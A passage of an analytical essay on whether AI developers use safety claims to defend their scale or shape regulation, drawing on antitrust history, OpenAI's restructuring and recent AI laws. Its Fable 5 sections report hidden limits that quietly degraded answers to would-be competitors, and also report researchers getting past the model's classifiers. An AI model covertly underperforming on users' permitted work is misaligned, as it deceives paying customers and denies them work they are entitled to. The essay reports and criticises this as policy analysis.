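The table applies the four tests to the main occasions when a company might have used safety to defend its size. It covers only each company's main arguments, so it may leave out passing references to safety in long court records.

| Occasion | Audience | Did it say safety depends on its size? | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Mostly the public | Yes, about safety spending | No breakup | No breakup, for other reasons |
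| Google search case, from 2024 | Federal court | No | Keep Chrome and its search data | Kept Chrome, had to share some data |
| Anthropic in the Google case, 2025 | Federal court | No | Keep Google's investment | Granted |
| AI partnerships, 2024–25 | American and British competition authorities | No | No intervention | No intervention |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Two state attorneys general | Partly | Approval of a new structure | Approved with conditions |
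| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | Investors | Partly | Money, and control for the founders | No official had to decide |

Facebook's argument is the closest precedent. In May 2019 Chris Hughes, one of the company's founders, called for the government to break it up. Mark Zuckerberg replied on French television that Facebook's safety budget that year was larger than its revenue when it went public in 2012. He said a successful business had made this possible, and that people who cared about elections should want a company able to spend billions protecting them. Later that month he told reporters that the safety budget exceeded Twitter's revenue.

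Zuckerberg used "safety" to mean removing fake accounts, election interference and harmful posts, which is mostly a matter of running a service. His argument has some merit, because software that detects fake accounts costs a lot to develop but little to use on another million users. But a larger network also has more abuse to deal with, so the size of the budget does not show that its users were safer. Separate companies could also have shared or bought the software. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta, in the Federal Trade Commission's case against it. He based the ruling on his finding that Meta did not currently hold a monopoly, not on its safety budget.

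Google faced much more direct pressure. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share search data with rivals. At first the department also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments. Barnett criticised this request as going well beyond ordinary merger rules.

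Much of Google's defence resembled AT&T's. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, wrote in November 2024 that the government's plan would chill the company's investment in AI and hurt American technological leadership. At the hearing in April 2025, Parisa Tabriz, who ran Chrome, testified that features protecting people from dangerous websites and stolen passwords relied on systems shared across Google. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, testified that the proposed data sharing would make it unviable to keep investing in research as Google had done. Tabriz made an integration claim about web security, and Pichai made a funding claim about search. On AI, Google cited investment in general and national leadership, not research into making AI safe.

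In September 2025 Judge Mehta let Google keep Chrome but ordered it to share some search data and barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts. He reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restraints, and gave weight to new competition from AI chatbots in search. Google appealed in January 2026, arguing that the court had underestimated competition and that sharing data would endanger users' privacy. Neither the ruling nor the appeal depended on AI safety.

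Anthropic had an obvious opportunity to raise safety in the same case. In February 2025 it told the court that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Reuters. The Justice Department dropped the proposed sale the next month, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry. Anthropic met the audience and request tests, and perhaps the result test, but its argument was about competition. That was probably the better argument, because an antitrust court has to consider competition and may not know how to weigh a claim about safety.

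Companies had even less reason to mention safety in the inquiries into AI partnerships. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Microsoft responded that such partnerships promoted competition and had helped make the United States a leader in AI. A year later, the commission's staff reported that the deals might make it harder for AI developers to switch suppliers and might reveal sensitive information to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The report did not require any company to change its deals.

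Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether investors in Anthropic and OpenAI had gained enough influence over them for merger law to apply. It decided that Google did not have enough influence over Anthropic and that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It also lacked jurisdiction over Amazon's investment in Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's British sales were too small. Anthropic had stressed its independence from its investors. The closest Microsoft came to a safety argument was its statement, after the authority's March 2025 decision on OpenAI, that the partnership promoted competition, innovation and "responsible AI development".

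These companies would also have found the argument awkward to make. A company accused of monopoly wants to show that it has plenty of capable rivals. If it also says that the public's safety depends on its unusual scale, regulators could ask why those rivals couldn't do the work. AT&T never had this difficulty, because it was a well-known monopoly that regulators had already accepted.

OpenAI's restructuring came much closer to the AT&T pattern. A nonprofit controlled the company that raised money from OpenAI's investors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if OpenAI misused the nonprofit's assets, though their role was to supervise a charity rather than enforce antitrust law. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make the company more conventional. It said that its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity required more capital than it had imagined, and that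 investors on this scale wanted ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in May 2025 that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

This funding claim was about OpenAI's whole mission, including safety research, but the company needed most of the money to build and run models. The attorneys general did not simply accept the proposal, and after discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control. In September, the attorneys general wrote to the company with concerns about safety, particularly for children, after reports of deaths connected with chatbots.

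The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee could require the company to reduce a danger, even by halting the release of a model, and the company's directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety matters. AT&T had offered its research as a reason for officials to leave its structure alone, whereas the attorneys general treated safety as a duty that OpenAI's new structure might weaken, and made the company promise to protect it.

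OpenAI got most of what it wanted after telling officials that its mission depended on raising enormous sums. How fully this amounts to arguing that safety research needs scale depends on how much of the mission one regards as safety research. The attorneys general may well have cared that OpenAI might otherwise struggle to raise money, but their conditions suggest they worried more about how the money would affect the company.

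### What can outsiders check?

California's regulators were eventually able to examine AT&T's spending on Bell Labs project by project, but no authority has examined an AI company's safety research in a comparable way.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but gave no figure for its spending, Wang and Soni reported. The best available figure is from July 2026, when safety work used 6% of research computing. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. These figures cover one week and leave out salaries, so they can't show how much Anthropic spends on safety in a year.

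The figures also depend on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so it called its safety figures conservative. AT&T did roughly the opposite when it charged telephone customers for its switchboard studies. But nobody outside Anthropic has checked how it sorted its projects.

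OpenAI's experience shows why safety promises need checking. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said publicly that it had struggled to get computing power. The public learned about the shortfall from people who left, because OpenAI did not have to report whether it was keeping its promise.

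Outsiders have had more success examining what companies say about danger. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates AI research, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR (2026)). Among other weaknesses, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report also depended heavily on evidence the public could not see.

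METR went much further in the assessment it published on 5 November. For about eleven weeks it studied Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that progress on the company's own index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall estimate had a wider range, 1.3 to 3. Employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

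Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety concern. But the removals leave readers to trust the judgement of METR, which depends on AI companies for access, though it takes no payment from them.

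The assessment was about the speed of progress, not the value of Anthropic's safety research. METR did not try to establish whether that research would have been worse at a smaller company, which is needed to test the claim that it depends on scale. Anthropic says it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators' tasks include monitoring figures such as the share of computing spent on safety. If the evaluators can publish their findings, a regulator would have at least some independent evidence the next time a company says that safety depends on its size.

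## Do AI companies use safety to win rules that favour large developers?

When Theodore Vail accepted public regulation of the telephone business, he also asked the state to protect AT&T from competitors. Critics accuse the leading AI developers of seeking a similar bargain. They say the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI so that governments will adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to benefit itself, or its largest firms, over the public.

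### How could a safety rule help the companies it regulates?

Much of the cost of following a safety rule is fixed. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year for testing, reports and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20% for one with $50 million. The large company may support the law because it hurts smaller rivals far more.

Some rules would be especially hard for developers of open models to follow. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or change it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off. The developer of an open model can do neither after release, so a law requiring both would in effect ban open models, which are often the cheapest competition.

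Officials also depend on developers for much of what they know about the dangers, just as utility commissions depended on telephone companies for information about costs. So the strongest form of the accusation doesn't require anyone to lie, because a company that sincerely fears AI will tend to recommend the precautions it already takes, and those will suit it better than they suit a newcomer.

### Who has made the accusation?

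On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects.

That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's charge. Meta was releasing open models and stood to lose from rules against them. That is a reason to check LeCun's argument carefully, but it does not refute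 it, and Altman's interests do not refute the case for licences either.

The companies' behaviour did not fit the accusation very well once legislators wrote a bill. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. OpenAI had earlier asked for licensing, which is stricter than what SB 1047 required, so its opposition looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation, at least in California, than a plan to capture a regulator.

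The most prominent accusation from a government official came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting startups. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the California law his company had supported that year exempted smaller developers, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

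Companies can also try to capture policy by preventing regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI laws. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that John O'Farrell, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, accused such groups of trying to "intimidate politicians" and silence debate.

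### Which developers do the laws burden?

Recent rules put most of their weight on large developers:

| Rule | Developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test for serious risks and reduce them |
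| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Large developers, broadly as in California | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal framework, 2026 | Developers of the most capable closed models | Let the government examine models before release, nominally as volunteers |

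The accusation doesn't fit California's law well. If compliance cost $10 million, a company just above the law's revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on it, and the startups Sacks wanted to protect fall far below that threshold. But Sacks was complaining about state laws in general, some of which regulate small companies that only use AI.

Anthropic may still have gained an advantage from SB 53, though over other large developers rather than startups. It had already published a safety plan, so complying took little extra work, while the law required less careful large rivals to publish one too.

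The European law gives the critics more support. It exempts open models from some paperwork, but the developer of an open model above the threshold has the same safety duties as the developer of a closed one, even though it has no control over what users do with the model.

Counting training operations is also a crude way to find the most dangerous models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that developers can arrange their computing to stay below a threshold, and that better algorithms make it less meaningful every year. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10²⁶ operations, as McCandlish said, a threshold meant for leading developers can miss some of their best models, and the companies with the best algorithms benefit most.

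The federal framework came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although LeCun had warned in 2025 that companies were scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The framework covers models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The burden therefore falls on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

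However, the framework could favour those companies in another way. It was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company whose staff already talk to the White House can find out what officials expect, while a new competitor may not know whether the framework applies to it.

### What did Anthropic do with Claude Fable 5?

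A product release, rather than a law, did most to revive the accusation. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for forbidden requests. If a user asked for help with hacking or dangerous biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

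Anthropic handled requests about building frontier models differently. It originally wrote in the system card, a 319-page document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that Fable would keep answering such requests, but less well, and that the limits would "not be visible to the user". The limits applied to work such as organising the first and largest stage of a model's training, spreading that training over many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic soon replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

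The original card listed three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could give the model a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This suggests that the limits would rarely affect ordinary programmers. The estimate is much less useful for judging the effect on competition, because few of Anthropic's customers build frontier models and the limits were aimed at the ones who do.

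The revised card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), keeps the company's original reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole, though "uncertain about the severity" of the risk. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that technical limits would avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban, so Anthropic was not alone in wanting to keep competitors from using its product, but hiding the restriction was new.

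### The backlash and the apology

Complaints began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the release mixed reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". His best argument was that Anthropic told users when it blocked a request about biological weapons, so it should not need to deceive them about AI research. He thought this difference made the measure look much more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position.

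Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He wrote that the frontier would keep advancing, but with more power in one company's hands. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work.

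Howard's objection is hard to answer. If the danger is that AI development is going too fast, Anthropic was the company best placed to slow it, and it did not propose to restrict itself. The limits make more sense if the danger comes from careless developers and Anthropic is unusually careful, but then their value depends on how accurately Anthropic judges its own caution.

Anthropic told Goldman on 10 June that it would make the limits visible, and it changed the system card the next day. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted the company's fuller explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard to find ways around it, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few mistakes.

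This engineering reason is believable, and it partly answers Lambert's question. But it also means Anthropic chose to mislead some paying customers so that it could launch faster. Anthropic asks the public to trust its warnings, so this was a bad decision even if nobody was thinking about competitors.

Anthropic now openly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but it has kept the restriction. It warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers, so the original figure of 0.03% may be too low for the new version. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Ng agreed. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, he asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to build competing software with its tools, and concluded that Anthropic had used "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors.

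Zvi defended the restriction itself in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He accepted that Anthropic's motive might be partly competition and partly safety, but thought it had a legitimate reason either way. Companies do not normally have to help their rivals. That is a reasonable defence of the restriction as a business decision, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that safety alone explains the restriction.

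### Does the restriction fit its stated reason?

Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards. But its classifiers sorted requests by topic, so a careful laboratory asking about training infrastructure would trigger them as easily as a careless one. In biology, Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users access to the abilities it had restricted. A similar programme for AI developers with good safeguards would have matched its stated reason much better.

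In the same system card, Anthropic also judged that its "threat model" for automated research was "not applicable" to the new model. The model was used heavily inside the company but did not seem close to replacing research scientists, and Anthropic had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A model can help a rival a good deal without replacing its scientists, so this judgement does not strictly contradict the decision to deceive customers, but it does make that decision harder to justify as urgent. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has since made the concern about acceleration look better founded than the company's June assessment implied.

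One heading in the card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". The phrase may only mean safeguards against use by competitors, but it shows that the staff who wrote it had competition in mind.

### How the episode affected cooperation on safety

Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

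That argument matters because the companies want permission to work together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a fear within the labs that cooperating with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny, and mentions that Anthropic had asked regulators what they would allow. On 4 June 2026, five days before the Fable release, Anthropic published an essay suggesting that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

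Competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel, so officials would need to believe that safety was the real purpose before they made an exception. Anthropic had quietly weakened its product for would-be competitors and called this a safety measure, which gave officials a reason to doubt the next proposal, even one from another company. That doubt would do the most harm if the proposal were a good one.

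Ball was working at a think tank when he criticised Anthropic, and he later took a job at OpenAI, in the week of 19 June (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He may not have had OpenAI's interests in mind when he made the criticism.

### The government withdraws Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June, a day after Anthropic corrected the system card, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

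Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explained that the department was probably relying on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter without first consulting the public. The government had never used these controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but doubted that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export.

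Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed sharply about how dangerous it was. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique that revealed minor, already known software flaws.

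Anthropic later tested the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that Amazon's particular discovery was not very dangerous, but it does not show that Fable's safeguards were strong enough in general. Transformer reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past them within hours and within days came close to a method that would work for almost any request. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* fairly noted in the government's favour that Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would have been a proper concern for national security officials.

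The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to share information about misuse. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticised the agreement for being private, which left the next company not knowing what rules to follow.

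Like Anthropic, OpenAI faced pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted. It complied but said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

A company that had captured its regulator would not have lost its two best models for nineteen days. The restrictions also did not protect the leading American companies from open competitors. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported that it overtook both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. The restrictions gave customers a new reason to want a model they could download, because they had just seen the US government switch off an American one.

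But although the withdrawal is evidence that Anthropic had failed to control the government, it is much weaker evidence that the company had never tried to influence the rules in its favour. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing, with protection against political favouritism. Ng thought Anthropic had helped to bring the order on itself, because officials are more likely to believe a product is dangerous when the company that makes it advertises the danger.

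The aftermath also gave large companies a bigger part in writing standards. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a system for rating the severity of safeguard failures. It invited other developers to join and asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal treatment may well be fair, but a company that helps to write a standard usually finds it easier to meet.

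### The Pentagon in 1956 and 2026

In the 1950s the Defense Department helped AT&T keep Western Electric by sending the Attorney General a warning that AT&T had drafted. In early 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the United States normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

The dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models. According to the digital rights group EFF, Anthropic had publicly refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and the government retaliated. The sanctions could have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars, but a court issued a preliminary injunction against them. When the Commerce Department ordered the withdrawal in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and wrote that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

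Some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same quarrel. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a competing explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If officials were punishing Anthropic, the order is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

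Military usefulness did not protect Anthropic as it had protected AT&T. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cited a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, so part of the defence establishment evidently valued Anthropic's work. However, the Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic in 2025, so it had other suppliers. In 1949, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission thought AT&T clearly better than its competitors for the work at Sandia. AT&T also accepted that work on terms that suited the government, whereas Anthropic insisted on limits.

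Anthropic's refusal is fairly strong evidence that it will give up money and political favour for some of its principles. But those principles concern how governments use AI, and a company could hold them sincerely while also benefiting from rules that hamper its competitors.

### Do delayed releases show sincerity?

Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and said that its skill at finding software flaws made it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic did not release a comparable model to the public until Fable in June. In the month before that launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company interested only in revenue would probably have sold the model sooner, because two months is a long time in this business.

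The technology analyst Ben Thompson was more suspicious. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he sympathised with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, since Anthropic called a model too dangerous and then sold a version of it two months later. His suspicion is understandable, but Anthropic had said it was delaying the release to develop safeguards, and the later version had safeguards that the earlier one lacked.

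A better objection is that a developer gives up less than it seems by holding back a model it can still use. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos to automate much of their own work while the public waited, so the company kept an advantage in building the next model. A delay therefore reduces a developer's sales but may extend its lead. The delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the company also stopped using the model.

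### Three separate questions

Arguments about capture often run together whether the risk is real, whether the company believes in it, and whether the rule helps the company. These can have different answers:

| Case | Was the risk real? | Did the company believe in it? | Did the rule help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, backed by DuPont from 1986 | Yes | Hard to say | Probably |
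| AT&T's protective devices for other firms' telephones | Little sign of it | Perhaps | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Disputed | Anthropic probably did | Slightly, if at all |
| Anthropic's limits on AI research with Fable 5 | Plausible, but of unknown size | Probably | Yes |
| The government's withdrawal of Fable 5 | Disputed | Anthropic did not | No |

DuPont was the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. The danger was real despite DuPont's commercial interest, and rejecting limits on the chemicals because of that interest would have been a serious mistake. AT&T's engineers may have sincerely feared for the telephone network, but it kept working without the protective devices.

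A company's sincere concern about safety does not determine who benefits from its actions. Transformer quoted a remark that actions taken out of real concern for safety "often look exactly like" actions taken to entrench one's own power. This is especially true when a company fears that a careless rival will reach powerful AI first, because anything that slows rivals then counts as a safety measure. People inside such a company may not be able to tell which motive is stronger.

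The questions also need different evidence. Tests of the models, preferably by outsiders, provide evidence about the risk. The best evidence of what AT&T believed came from internal memoranda that investigators obtained years later, and no comparable files about the Fable decision are public. The effect on competition is the easiest to study, since it depends on who has to comply and what it costs them.

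A regulator can often act without determining what a company believes, by asking whether a narrower rule would address the same danger. For example, Anthropic could offer Fable's full abilities to any developer whose safeguards an independent evaluator had approved. That would address the fear of careless rivals just as well, but would protect Anthropic far less from competitors with good safeguards.

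## Would antitrust law accept safety research as a defence?

If a company had broken antitrust law, a judge would probably not excuse it on the grounds that its research made the public safer. American courts count benefits to competition in a defendant's favour, but since 1978 the Supreme Court has refused to treat public safety as a reason to restrain competition. Safety research could still affect the judge's choice of remedy, and it could matter much more in a settlement, where officials can consider almost anything.

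### The rule of reason

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors automatically, or "per se". The main examples are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Judges apply the rule of reason to most other agreements. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a particular market, for instance by raising prices or reducing quality.
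2. The defendant must then show that the restraint also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

Some courts add a fourth step, in which they weigh the remaining harm against the benefit.

Suppose several AI developers agree to use the same test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A small rival sues and shows that the test's cost keeps newcomers out. The developers reply that the test lets customers compare models and trust them more. The rival answers that a cheaper test would do this as well. Few cases get this far. The law professor Michael Carrier found in 2009 that courts had decided 97% of rule-of-reason cases over the previous decade at the first step, because the plaintiff could not show harm.

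The developers' reply counts because it is about what customers get. A reply that the test protects humanity would face a precedent about engineers.

### The engineers' safety argument

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued. The Society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would make buildings and bridges dangerous.

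In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called a defence based on public safety "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not decide whether price competition made bridges less safe, because it thought the answer made no difference. Congress had chosen competition, and only Congress could make an exception. The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the statute.

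The Court has not relaxed its position since. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges could give their athletes, it unanimously declined to exempt restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives" from antitrust law.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, expects judges to be similarly unreceptive to the claim that competition in AI is too dangerous. He allows that they might treat AI differently, because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But this kind of argument would not be new, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

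Safety can still count as a defence when customers want it. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court accepted that Apple's control over iPhone apps protected users' security and privacy, which distinguished the iPhone from its rivals and gave buyers more choice. An AI company could use the same defence for a rule that stopped outside programs from stealing its users' data. Research that reduces the risk of catastrophe is harder to defend this way, because most of the people it protects are not customers.

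### Benefits in another market

Merger law has a stricter rule. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia argued that merging would let them compete with New York's banks for large loans and would help the local economy. The Supreme Court held that more competition for large loans could not make up for less competition among banks in Philadelphia. It also held that a merger that harms competition is illegal even if it seems beneficial on some wider reckoning of "social or economic debits and credits".

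If two AI companies merged and the price of AI coding tools rose, they could not defend the merger by arguing that the merged company would do more research on controlling dangerous models. This rule is less settled outside mergers, and the Supreme Court left open in *Alston* whether it applies there.

### What could a dominant AI company argue?

A court judging a single dominant company first examines how it got or kept its monopoly. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the federal appeals court in Washington used steps much like the rule of reason. Once the government shows that the company's conduct shut out rivals, the company can reply that the conduct made its product better or cheaper to provide.

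A judge would almost certainly find an AI company liable if it had kept 80% of its market through contracts that forbid cloud providers to offer rival models, even if it did safety research. If the government sued for a breakup, the company could say that a breakup would end the research, but that would not justify the contracts. The company could also say that it needed the profits from the contracts to pay for the research, but any monopolist can name something worthwhile that it does with its profits.

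The argument has a better chance when the judge chooses a remedy. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court agreed that the company had broken the law but set aside an order to split it in two. The trial judge had not held a hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy, and the appeals court wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had caused the monopoly. It also noted that splitting a company that had grown as a single unit is harder than undoing a merger. Judge Mehta likewise considered causation when he let Google keep Chrome.

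An AI company could call witnesses to testify that its safety researchers need daily access to the largest models and the people who train them. If two remedies would restore competition, the judge could choose the one that did less damage to the research. But when the Supreme Court required DuPont to sell its General Motors shares in 1961, it said that hardship matters only in a choice between remedies that work. The government could also propose a split that kept the laboratory and the model developers together, as Baxter did with Bell Labs.

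### Why a settlement was different for AT&T

In the 1950s AT&T had to persuade officials, who were free to consider national defence, the age of the case and their own chances of winning. A judge deciding whether AT&T had broken the law would have had much less freedom to consider such things. No court ruled that Bell Labs' work excused AT&T's treatment of its rivals. In the second antitrust case, the research mattered mainly when Judge Greene reviewed the terms of the settlement.

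AT&T settled in 1956, before the Supreme Court decided the Philadelphia and engineers' cases. Its lawyers could therefore have been more hopeful about a trial than an AI company's lawyers should be today, but they still preferred to settle.

### The Tunney Act

Congress tried to make such settlements less private with the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act, known as the Tunney Act. It became law in December 1974, a month after the government sued AT&T for the second time. When the Justice Department wants to settle a civil antitrust suit by consent decree, it must publish the terms, explain their likely effect on competition, and describe the alternatives it considered. The public has 60 days to comment, and the department must respond. The judge must then decide whether the decree is in the public interest.

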